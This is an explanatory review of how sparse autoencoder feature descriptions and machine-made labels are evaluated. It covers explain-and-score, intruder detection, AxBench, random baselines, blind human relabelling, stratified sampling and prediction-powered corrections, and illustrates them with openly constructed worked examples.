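Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 200 features at random from each SAE. For each feature, they showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activate it most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". They collected 100 test texts, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not. A separate GPT-4o-mini instance read the description and predicted which of these texts activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions.

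The reference labels here are the feature's own activations, which do not come from an annotator. A high score is therefore good evidence that the judge can predict the feature's activations from the description, but weaker evidence that the feature detects the described concept, because the judge may misidentify that concept.

Suppose a feature activates on every text that contains the word "bank". Most of its strongest examples are about loans, so the first model describes it as "finance". Of the 50 activating test texts, 40 are about money and 10 are about rivers. A judge that applies this description correctly gets 40 of these right, while a judge that wrongly counts river banks as finance gets all 50. The table gives each judge's score on the whole test for two ways of choosing the non-activating texts.

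| Non-activating texts | Judge that understands finance | Judge that counts river banks as finance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random texts, one of them about finance | 89% | 99% |
| 25 random texts on other subjects, 25 about finance without the word "bank" | 65% | 75% |

The worse judge gives the feature a higher score in both rows. Using one model for both steps makes this more likely, as with Mistral's ratings of its own tags in Atlas. The choice of non-activating texts matters even more in this example. Few random texts are about finance, so they rarely show that the feature misses finance texts without the word "bank".

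### Choosing the test texts and the judge

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new way to train SAEs and tests each description on 15 texts that the describing model has not seen. Otherwise, a description that only lists words from its examples could get a high score.

One published prompt presents 15 texts and asks about a feature described as words for round or circular shapes. Nine of the texts contain no such word, so they are easy to reject. Another text mentions "the eleventh round" of a sports series. Texts like this are the most informative because they distinguish a feature for shapes, which should be inactive, from a feature for the word "round", which should be active.

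The test texts should also cover weak activations. Descriptions usually come from a feature's strongest examples and may not fit the weaker ones, which can look different. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B four texts that strongly activated a feature and one that only weakly activated it. Llama picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

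Jin and colleagues replaced the judge, GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5, and the mean scores of all five SAE types changed by less than 0.01 and stayed in the same order. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on quirks of GPT-5-mini, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, because the two models belong to the same family and even models from different companies often make the same errors.

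### Comparing the judge with people

Jin and colleagues also had three people repeat the whole procedure for 30 features. Each person read the activating examples, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. But the feature scores based on each person's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.74 with those based on GPT-5-mini's, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

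These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Each person made 450 predictions, 10 to 15 of which differed from GPT-5-mini's. With only 15 texts per feature, one different prediction can change a feature's score by almost 7 percentage points. Most SAE types in the paper averaged about 0.92, or just over one mistake per feature, so a dozen such differences can change the ranking of many features.

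The study therefore supports using GPT-5-mini to compare averages over many features, but not to decide which of two features has the better description. Easy texts, on which everyone answers no, also raise the match rate. Because people and GPT-5-mini saw the same kinds of examples, the study cannot show whether those examples represent everything that activates a feature.

### Random baselines

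An evaluator can also check whether features that have learned little get high scores. Korznikov and colleagues tried this on SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 features. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the model's activations. The researchers set one of these parts to random values and restricted how much it could change in training:

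- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay random and the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points has to stay at or above 0.8.
- *Frozen encoder*: the pattern that activates each feature stays random, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

With the soft-frozen decoder, features averaged 0.88 on explain-and-score, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

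That conclusion is too strong for explain-and-score, because the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees, and the encoder learns freely. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better test, since explain-and-score measures when features activate. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The fully trained SAE had a mean score of 0.90, so at least two thirds of its features must have scored above 0.7. Explain-and-score therefore distinguishes learned activation patterns from random ones. But random patterns sometimes score 0.75 or higher, so a score of 0.75 on a single feature doesn't show that its activation pattern was learned.

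Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, almost all among the most common, although the SAEs reproduced the data fairly well. An SAE's dictionary can therefore lack most of the true features, and explain-and-score cannot detect this because it tests only the features in the dictionary.

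### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose check features without descriptions, using *intruder detection*. An evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the fifth, the intruder. The four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so they activate it about equally strongly. The researchers highlight the activating words in those four and random words in the intruder.

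The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time, or 78% for the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tried, was right 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with theirs.

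The four larger models agreed with each other slightly more (0.85 to 0.91) than with people (0.77 to 0.84). This could mean that the models make similar mistakes. It could also be because the human scores are noisier, since people saw 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature and the models saw 100.

Intruder detection uses no description, so the describing model's mistakes cannot affect the judge, but for the same reason it cannot validate a name. The feature for the word "bank" would get an excellent score because the highlighted word is the same in all four texts, and it would get the same score if a website listed it as "finance". The method is therefore most useful as a first step, for finding which features have a recognisable pattern before anyone names them.

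### Agreement with earlier machine descriptions

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without reading any examples. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with machine-written descriptions. The paper measured success by *reference agreement*, the share of new descriptions that agree with Neuronpedia's description of the same feature. The best model scored between 52% and 81%, depending on the test set.

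| Entry | Training descriptions | Test descriptions | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia | Compared with Neuronpedia |
| Annotator | Language models that read activating examples | Same kind of pipeline | Qwen3-30B |
| Filter | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | None |

The training and test features are different, but their descriptions all come from Neuronpedia, and the same Qwen model filtered the descriptions and judged agreement. If Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to name a topic when a feature responds to a specific word, the new model can learn the same mistake and still be scored as correct.

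Meng and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often the source is wrong. Before filtering, they read the examples for 200 random features from one SAE. They found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Filtering removed many of the bad descriptions, and they found that a sample of 50 remaining descriptions generally fitted their examples. But Qwen does the filtering, so its errors can still get through.

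The judge is also lenient. It is instructed to count two descriptions as agreeing if one is broader than the other or if they have a strong direct association, so "finance" and "the word bank" would probably pass. In one published case, Neuronpedia describes a feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new model describes it as "forever". The feature's strongest activation is always on the word "forever", so the new description is better, but on reference agreement it can at most score as equal to Neuronpedia's.

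The researchers acknowledge that agreement with the reference does not show that a description is correct. The feature's activations on new texts would be a more independent test, and every SAE can produce them.

### How AxBench builds its detection test

Explain-and-score starts from a feature and looks for its concept. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced, starts from a concept and tests how well different methods detect it. Its 500 concepts for each tested layer are Neuronpedia descriptions of SAE features in two Gemma models. The examples are answers to everyday instructions, and they come from two language models:

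- For positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept into its answer. It does this for both the training and the test set.
- For ordinary negative examples, the Gemma model under study answers an instruction normally. These also appear in both sets.
- For hard negative examples, GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in a text about rivers when the concept is finance. These appear only in the test set.

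Each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The table gives the mean AUC over all concepts and four layers.

| Method | Learns from the training examples? | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of positives and negatives | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the concept's presence | No | 0.929 |
| SAE feature with the best AUC on the training examples | Yes, to choose the feature | 0.917 |
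| Word counts ("bag of words") | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that the description came from | No | 0.695 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that SAEs are not competitive at detecting concepts. The low score in the last row certainly shows that picking a feature by its Neuronpedia description works poorly. Whether it also shows that the features themselves are poor detectors depends on how AxBench made its examples.

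### Which methods AxBench's choices favour

In the training set, GPT-4o-mini wrote every positive example and Gemma wrote every negative one. A method that learns from these examples can therefore learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the concept. In the test set, such a method would rank all positives above the ordinary negatives, but could not distinguish them from the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. If h is the share of negatives that are hard, its AUC would be

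1 − h/2.

If one in four negatives is hard, a detector that has no information about any concept would score 0.875. The four methods that learn from the examples all have this advantage, but the unselected SAE feature does not. The high score for word counts suggests that superficial cues can raise scores a lot, and Wu and colleagues write that the word-count method exploits statistical biases in machine-written text.

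Subject matter is another cue. The positives come from whichever genre suits the concept (text, code or mathematics), while the ordinary negatives are 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. For a programming concept, recognising code would therefore be enough to separate most positives from most ordinary negatives.

The hard negatives make it harder to score well by using either shortcut or by learning a keyword. Reporting the AUC separately for ordinary and hard negatives would show how much each method relies on such cues.

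Taking the concepts from SAE descriptions helps the SAE's score because every concept on the list has a feature that supposedly detects it, which an outside list would not guarantee. But it lowers the score when a description is wrong. If a feature activates on the word "bank" and Neuronpedia labels it "finance", GPT-4o-mini writes finance texts without the word "bank" as positives and texts about river banks as hard negatives, and the feature misclassifies many of them. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAE's low score.

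Choosing an SAE feature by its AUC on the training examples avoids bad descriptions and raises the score by 0.222. Some of this increase probably comes from finding better features for the concepts, but some may come from choosing features that respond to GPT-4o-mini's style. AxBench cannot separate these two effects, though the test labels are not used to choose the feature.

The language model that rates each text cannot learn from the training examples either. It is also at a disadvantage because it can only give a 0, 1 or 2, and AUC counts a tie between a positive and a negative example as half a success.

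### Relabelling features with users' tags

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded to AxBench by replacing the machine-generated descriptions with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of words in each post that activated it, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts with a high share. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

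They then amplified these features to steer the model's answers. In the original AxBench steering test, where the maximum score is 2, SAEs averaged 0.17, compared with 0.62 for a fine-tuning method called LoRA and 0.89 for prompting. With the new labels, SAE features from several forums did about as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting.

This result concerns steering, not detection, so it does not contradict the AUC of 0.695. It does support the suspicion that bad descriptions hurt SAE performance in AxBench. The tags come from people who did not describe the features, and steering tests the features on something other than the posts used for matching.

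The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the concepts changed too. Tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting also did better with tags. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only their 50 best pairs and chose a steering strength for each pair, while Wu and colleagues drew their concepts from the whole list. Still, the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so the labels were not the only cause of the improvement.

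### Choosing the best of thousands of features

Searching a dictionary for the feature that best matches a concept is reasonable, but scoring that feature on the same labels used to choose it inflates the result. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 useless features, each of which activates on a random half of all texts. The feature that agrees most often with the concept labels will almost certainly match more than half of them by chance, but on new texts it should match only about half.

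| Labelled texts used for the search | Likely agreement of the best feature | Its agreement on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 50% |

With 20 texts, a useless feature agrees with at least 18 of the labels about once in 5,000 tries, so a dictionary of 10,000 probably contains one or two that do. Choosing the feature that best matches the labels can therefore inflate its score, even when the labels are perfect. The remedy is to choose the feature with one set of labelled texts and score it on another, as Wu and colleagues did.

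Testing on new texts from the same source does not rule out every chance success. A random feature in a real SAE is still computed from the language model's activations, which contain information about many concepts, so it can have a genuine but weak relationship with one of them. When Korznikov and colleagues used labels to choose the single best feature for concepts such as sentiment or profession, a probe on that feature had an accuracy of 0.70 for a fully trained SAE and 0.65 for one with a frozen random encoder. Guessing would give 0.50, so most of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing was also achieved without training the encoder.

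### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used human labels instead of machine descriptions. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute in CUB, the bird dataset, and each object type in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they looked for the feature whose activations best matched the labels. They also tried combining up to three features, counting the concept as present if any of them was active. They scored each match by the F1 between the chosen features and the labels.

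Klotz and colleagues chose and scored the features on the same labels, which inflates the matching score as described above. They noticed that even an untrained SAE scored higher when its dictionary was larger, so they subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. This removes much of the inflation, but the correction is approximate because trained and untrained features do not activate equally often. Scoring on held-out images would be a cleaner correction.

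Their second test avoids the problem by using new images. They had an image generator edit photographs so that the images in each pair differ in one respect. In *synCUB*, a bird's breast might change from solid to spotted while the species, pose and background stay the same. In *synCOCO*, one type of object disappears from a scene. A classifier checked the edits, and then people did.

If a feature detects spotted breasts, it should become active when the spots appear. The researchers' score for this, TAPAScore, is

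Δ(added) − Δ(removed),

where each Δ is the change in how often the matched features are active. Suppose the features matched to "spotted breast" are active on 20% of the original photographs and 50% of the edited ones, and those matched to "solid breast" fall from 60% to 40%. The score is then 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

The two tests often disagreed. For TopK, a common SAE type, larger dictionaries matched the CUB labels better, up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited attributes peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with dictionary size before levelling off, while the response to edits eventually declined for three of the four SAE types. Across all the SAEs, the two scores rose together on the CUB bird images but had little relationship, or a negative one, on the COCO scenes.

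A feature can match an attribute's labels without responding to the attribute because it detects something that usually accompanies it. On CUB, that may well be the species. A feature that recognises a species with a spotted breast matches many of the "spotted breast" labels, but does not change when an editor removes the spots from the photograph. Kazmierczak and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP's own concept scores. Having new annotators label the same photographs would not reveal it.

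In the test on edited images, the image generator may change more than the intended attribute, although the researchers found that features matched to other attributes stayed stable. If the original labels are poor, the matching step picks the wrong features, which then fail this test even if the dictionary contains better ones.

### SAE features and ordinary probes

Sparse probing trains a probe on SAE features. It needs no descriptions of the features, and the labels can come from existing datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested it on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and identifying an athlete's sport. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with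 five standard methods that use the model's activations directly.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" picked the best method for each of 113 tasks on validation data and reported its AUC on separate test data, once with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes among the options and once without. SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC. They also did not help when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When training labels were randomly flipped, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary linear probe in a direct comparison.

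A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes access to every word of the text and ordinary probes only the last word, SAE probes did best on 19.6% of the tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use every word, that figure fell to 8.7%. On images, Klotz and colleagues found that linear probes detected attributes much better than any matched set of SAE features, though the probes had an advantage because they were trained on the labels and the SAE features were not.

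Kantamneni and colleagues also found descriptions that would mislead a user. One feature distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989, but its machine-written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, described as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. Its description was accurate for English text, so an explain-and-score test on an English corpus would not reveal the weaker performance in French.

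SAE features are learned without labels, so they can sometimes reveal labelling errors. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences where the feature conflicted with the labels did look ungrammatical. Three language models then voted on 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The true error rate may be lower, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check. An ordinary probe revealed the same kind of errors, so the SAE was not essential for finding them.

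The researchers then scored several detectors against the vote. Overall, the single feature was about as accurate as the ordinary probe, which had been trained on the original labels. The feature did considerably better on the sentences whose labels the vote contradicted, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would get half of those sentences right and copying the original labels would get none. Since the two were about equally accurate overall, the feature must have done worse on the remaining sentences. It therefore agreed less with the original labels in both groups. A team with only those labels would have ranked it below the probe, even though it was about as accurate when scored against the vote.

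## Relabelling with independent annotators and an independent concept list

New labels improve a test only if they do not repeat the mistakes in the old ones. Whether they do depends on who labels the texts, what the annotators can see while they work, which texts they receive, and which concept list they use.

### The procedure

The order of the steps matters because anyone who has seen the pipeline's labels can no longer define the concept or label texts independently of them.

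1. Fix the claim. "Detects finance" is too vague to test. "Finds at least 80% of the finance passages in English-language news, with at least 90% precision" specifies the texts and the result that would refute it.
2. Write the definitions. Someone who has not seen the pipeline's labels or the detector's output describes what counts as finance and decides hard cases, such as lotteries, in advance.
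3. Sample the texts at random from the material that the claim covers, including texts that the detector did not flag.
4. Label them blind. At least three people who had no part in the pipeline label each text separately, without seeing the detector's output or the original label.
5. Measure how often the annotators disagree before they discuss anything, then settle each disagreement by majority or discussion.
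6. Score both the detector and the original labels against the new labels.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Annotators who see a language model's answer first tend to adopt it even when it is demonstrably wrong, which Dietz and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. Even if the answer is hidden, annotators given a batch of only flagged texts soon notice that the answer is nearly always yes, so the team should mix flagged and unflagged texts in random order.

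Annotators who label blind can miss things. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to scan records of AI agents taking tests. The scanners looked for flaws in the tests, such as a file that contains the answer. Human reviewers found some flaws difficult or impossible to spot without the scanners. The reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded the final test set, so the reported agreement between scanners and people may be too high. It is safer to record a blind label first, then show the annotator the detector's evidence and record any change separately. Dietz and colleagues also suggest planting wrong answers among the machine's labels to check that people still read critically.

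The disagreement in step 5 shows how much random error the new labels contain. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If three annotators are each wrong on 5% of texts, independently of one another, their majority is wrong on only about 0.7%. A majority helps less with texts that everyone finds hard, so it is worth reporting the detector's score separately for texts on which the annotators were unanimous. Even unanimous annotators can share a misunderstanding.

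Scoring the original labels as well lets the team count shared errors directly, so it no longer needs the bounds on true accuracy. Suppose annotators relabel 400 of the passages from the finance example. The detector and the original labels are both right on 384, the detector alone is wrong on 4, and both are wrong on 12. The detector is therefore 96% accurate and the original labels are 97% accurate, and the detector repeats all 12 of the labelling model's errors. If the errors were independent, the two would probably share one or none. Reading the 12 passages shows that they all mention river banks.

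### Why the sample must include unflagged texts

Checking the texts that a detector flags gives its precision but not its recall, because the positives it missed are all among the unflagged texts. There are usually so many unflagged texts that finding no positives in a sample of them proves little. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 texts, and annotators find that 90% of the flagged texts are positive, so the detector has found 900. They also read 300 of the 99,000 unflagged texts and find no positives, but the detector could still have missed hundreds among the rest.

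But when a random sample of n texts contains no positives, the 95% upper limit for their share is about 3/n. Here that is 1%, or 990 missed texts, so recall could be as low as

900 / (900 + 990) ≈ 48%.

To show that recall is at least 90%, annotators would have to read about 3,000 unflagged texts without finding a positive.

Low recall can easily go unnoticed. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million online comments, about 100,000 of which people had labelled toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

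*Stratified sampling* makes better use of the annotators' time. The team divides the texts into groups, called strata, by how likely each text is to contain the concept, and samples more heavily from the likelier groups. It then weights each labelled text by the number of texts it represents. In this example, a second model has sorted the unflagged texts.

| Group | Texts | Labelled | Positive | Weight | Estimated positives |
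|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Unflagged, but the second model suspects the concept | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Unflagged, and the second model does not suspect it | 95,000 | 400 | 0 | 237.5 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 900 out of 1,300, or 69%. Without the weights it would be 90 out of 110, or 82%. If the last group really contains no positives, the estimate of 400 missed texts has a standard error of about 85. With a simple random sample of 600 unflagged texts, the standard error would be about 256, because the sample would probably contain only two or three positives.

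The last group is still a problem because it could contain about 710 positives even though the annotators found none in the 400 texts they checked. Finding one would have lowered the estimated recall to 59%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), a paper on building image classifiers quickly, stratified its test images by model score but left out the weights, partly because they become extremely large in the lowest group. That produces a balanced, demanding test set for comparing classifiers, but the unweighted figures do not estimate recall in the full collection.

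In their simulation, Wei and colleagues used a trained classifier's scores to sort comments into groups of equal size. They labelled a small pilot sample from each group and used it to decide where to label more. The best design needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but cannot bias the estimate, since people still decide every label. Sorting works best with scores from something other than the detector under test, because the detector probably gives its own worst misses very low scores.

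Rare concepts still take a lot of labelling, even with these methods. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of recall requires about 100 confirmed positives. If one in ten records were positive, finding that many would mean reading about 1,000 randomly chosen records. They aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per benchmark and weighted the results, but still struggled to reach 100 confirmed positives.

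### Training and testing on two annotators' labels

If a detector's score falls when a new annotator relabels the test set, the detector may have copied the old annotator's mistakes, or the new annotator may be careless. A *crossed design* helps separate these explanations. Researchers train one detector on annotator A's labels and another on annotator B's, then test each detector on both sets of labels.

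In the following constructed example, A is the labelling model that marks all river banks as finance, which affects 3% of passages. B is a person who never marks cryptocurrency stories as finance, which affects 2% of passages. B also makes random errors on 3%. Each detector learns its annotator's systematic error and makes other mistakes on 1% of passages.

| | Tested on A's labels | Tested on B's labels |
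|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's labels | 99% | 91% |
| Trained on B's labels | 94% | 96% |

The annotator effect is the average same-annotator score minus the average cross-annotator score:

½(99 + 96) − ½(91 + 94) = 5 points.

The effect is 5 points, made up of the 3% of passages that A systematically gets wrong and the 2% that B systematically gets wrong. The first row shows a difference of 8 points because it also includes 3 points from B's random slips, which lower the score of B's own detector too.

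The annotator effect therefore measures how consistently the two annotators differ, not how often either is wrong. The detectors' true accuracies are 96% and 97%, so the cross-annotator scores are too low. If both annotators had mislabelled river banks, the effect would have been only 2 points and the error would have gone unnoticed. The two annotators should therefore be as different as possible, such as a language model and a group of people.

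Balog and colleagues' search experiment comes close to a crossed design. The annotator effect is 0.114, calculated from the scores of its oracle rankings, which followed the human labels, and of Gemini 1.5 Flash's rankings. That is large on a scale with a maximum of 1, but a different Gemini model judged the rankings, and the oracle used the test labels themselves.

The same approach works for the concept list and the data source. Crossing all three factors would require eight detectors and eight test sets, so it is more practical to keep one detector and change one factor at a time, then all three together. The scores here are invented.

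| Annotator | Concept list | Data source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | 99% |
| New | Same | Same | 96% |
| Same | New | Same | 97% |
| Same | Same | New | 93% |
| New | New | New | 85% |

The separate changes lower the score by 3, 2 and 6 points, or 11 in total, but changing everything lowers it by 14, possibly because the new source is a travel site with many river banks. In the fourth row the old annotator labels that site, so the detector's misclassifications of river banks still count as correct, whereas in the last row they count as errors. Changing one factor at a time can therefore underestimate the problem, and a team that can build only one new test set should change all three factors at once.

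A new concept list needs a mapping to the old one, for example from "money and markets" to "finance". Whoever writes the mapping should do so before seeing any scores.

### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

People can seldom label enough texts for a precise estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines many machine labels with a few human ones. The evaluator uses the human-labelled sample to estimate the error in the machine-based estimate, then subtracts it.

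To estimate a detector's accuracy, let f be 1 if the detector matches the machine's label on a text and 0 if it does not, and let y be the same for the human label. With N texts that only the machine has labelled and n texts that both have labelled, the estimate is

(average of f over the N texts) − (average of f − y over the n texts).

Suppose a second language model labels 10,000 passages and the detector matches it on 92% of them. People and the model both label another 400. On these, the detector matches the model on 91.5% and the people on 90%, so the correction is 1.5 points and the estimated accuracy is 90.5%. The 95% interval is

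±1.96 √(σ²₍f−y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N),

where the σ² terms are the variances of f − y and of f. If the model mislabelled 12 of the 400 passages, this comes to ±1.8 points. The human labels alone would give 90% ± 2.9 points, and reaching ±1.8 with them would take about 1,100 labels instead of 400.

For yes-or-no concepts, f and y differ exactly when the labelling model is wrong, so its labels help a lot only if it is wrong much less often than the detector. In this example, the labelling model is wrong on 3% of passages and the detector on 10%. Circular labels do not bias the corrected estimate, but they make it only slightly more precise. In the original finance example, the labelling model is wrong on 3% and the detector on 4%, so even unlimited labels from it would narrow the interval by only about 13%.

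If the machine's labels are bad enough, the interval can be wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying f by a weight λ in both averages and choosing λ from the data. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the machine's predictions are biased.

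The method has three main assumptions:

- The human labels are right. If people share the machine's error, the correction leaves it in place.
- Both samples come at random from the same population. The basic formula does not fit a stratified sample, which needs weights.
- The machine has not learned from the n human-labelled texts. A team that refines its labelling prompt on those texts will make the machine look too accurate there, and the correction will be too small.

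*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a variant for a team that has no good labelling model and must train one on its human labels. The team trains the model on part of the labels, calculates the correction on the rest, and repeats this with a different part held out each time.

Another correction, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses the judge's error rates. Let q₁ be the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, and p the share of all outputs that it accepts. The true accuracy is then

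(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the finance example, the labelling model accepts all 960 of the detector's correct answers and rejects only 10 of its 40 wrong ones, so q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0.25. It accepts 99% of the answers overall, and the formula gives (0.99 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 96%, the detector's true accuracy.

These error rates depend on the detector. The rival detector that classifies river banks correctly is 99% accurate, but the labelling model accepts only 96% of its answers. If the evaluator pools both detectors to calculate q₀ and q₁, the formula gives 101% for the worse detector and 94% for the better one. With separate rates for each detector, it gives the correct 96% and 99%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report whether they calibrated the judge separately for each model. In one of its case studies, the judge could hardly distinguish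 one model's right answers from its wrong ones. Several correction methods then favoured the wrong model with high confidence, and even PPI++ gave distorted comparisons.

### When a model can stand in for a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* provides a rule for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each text, whether the model or that person matches more of the remaining annotators. The model beats the person if a significance test supports

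ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε.

Here ρ(model) is the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ(person) is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost, and the paper suggests 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple tests.

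A model can pass this test despite a systematic error. Suppose three crowd workers label 100 passages perfectly, and the labelling model is wrong only on the three that mention river banks. For each worker, ρ(model) is 0.97 and ρ(person) is 1. Since 0.97 is significantly above 1 − 0.1, the model beats all three workers. It may be a good replacement for them in general, but not for testing a detector trained on its labels. Anyone using the test for that purpose also has to check the label lineage. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation only, but warn that models trained on overlapping data may still share biases.

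The test requires the same people to label every text, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. With the default settings, the model passes if

α(with model) > α(people) − 0.1 × (1 − α(people))

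holds with 95% confidence. If the people's alpha is 0.6, for example, the model may lower it by at most 0.04. In the river bank example the workers agree perfectly, so the allowance is zero and the model fails. If each worker mislabelled about 10% of the passages at random, the model would probably pass despite its river bank errors.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 35% of 201 pairings. They passed in 47% when each could use the best of up to five prompting techniques. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because extra attempts increase the chance of passing by luck. A team that tries several prompts should choose one on separate texts before running the test.

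One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, and here they were 94% accurate. Passing means little when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement between people, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also say that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the people.

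### Testing the concept list

Relabelling with the old concept list cannot reveal concepts that the list omits or merges. Testing the list requires a second list from a different source, and there are three practical ways to get one.

| Source of the second list | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People describe texts in their own words | Can reveal concepts that nobody expected | Somebody has to group the descriptions |
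| An existing expert taxonomy | Careful definitions, made without the pipeline | Made for another purpose, and may be out of date |
| A list built from other data | Cheap for thousands of concepts | Repeats any fault in the method of building lists |

In free description, annotators read randomly chosen texts and write down what each is about, without seeing any list. If a missing concept occurs in 1% of texts, 300 texts have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The people who group the descriptions should not know the pipeline's list either, or they may sort everything into its categories. In Guide Labs' naming study, people chose names freely, but they saw word lists for concepts that Atlas already had rather than randomly chosen texts, so they could not discover a missing concept.

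If a language model proposed the original concept list, an expert taxonomy is less independent of it than it looks, because the model has probably read well-known taxonomies. Dietz and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an evaluation relies on information that only the human judges should have, but a language model can guess it.

If the team builds the concept list from other texts, it should also change the method, because the same clustering method would probably merge the same similar concepts again.

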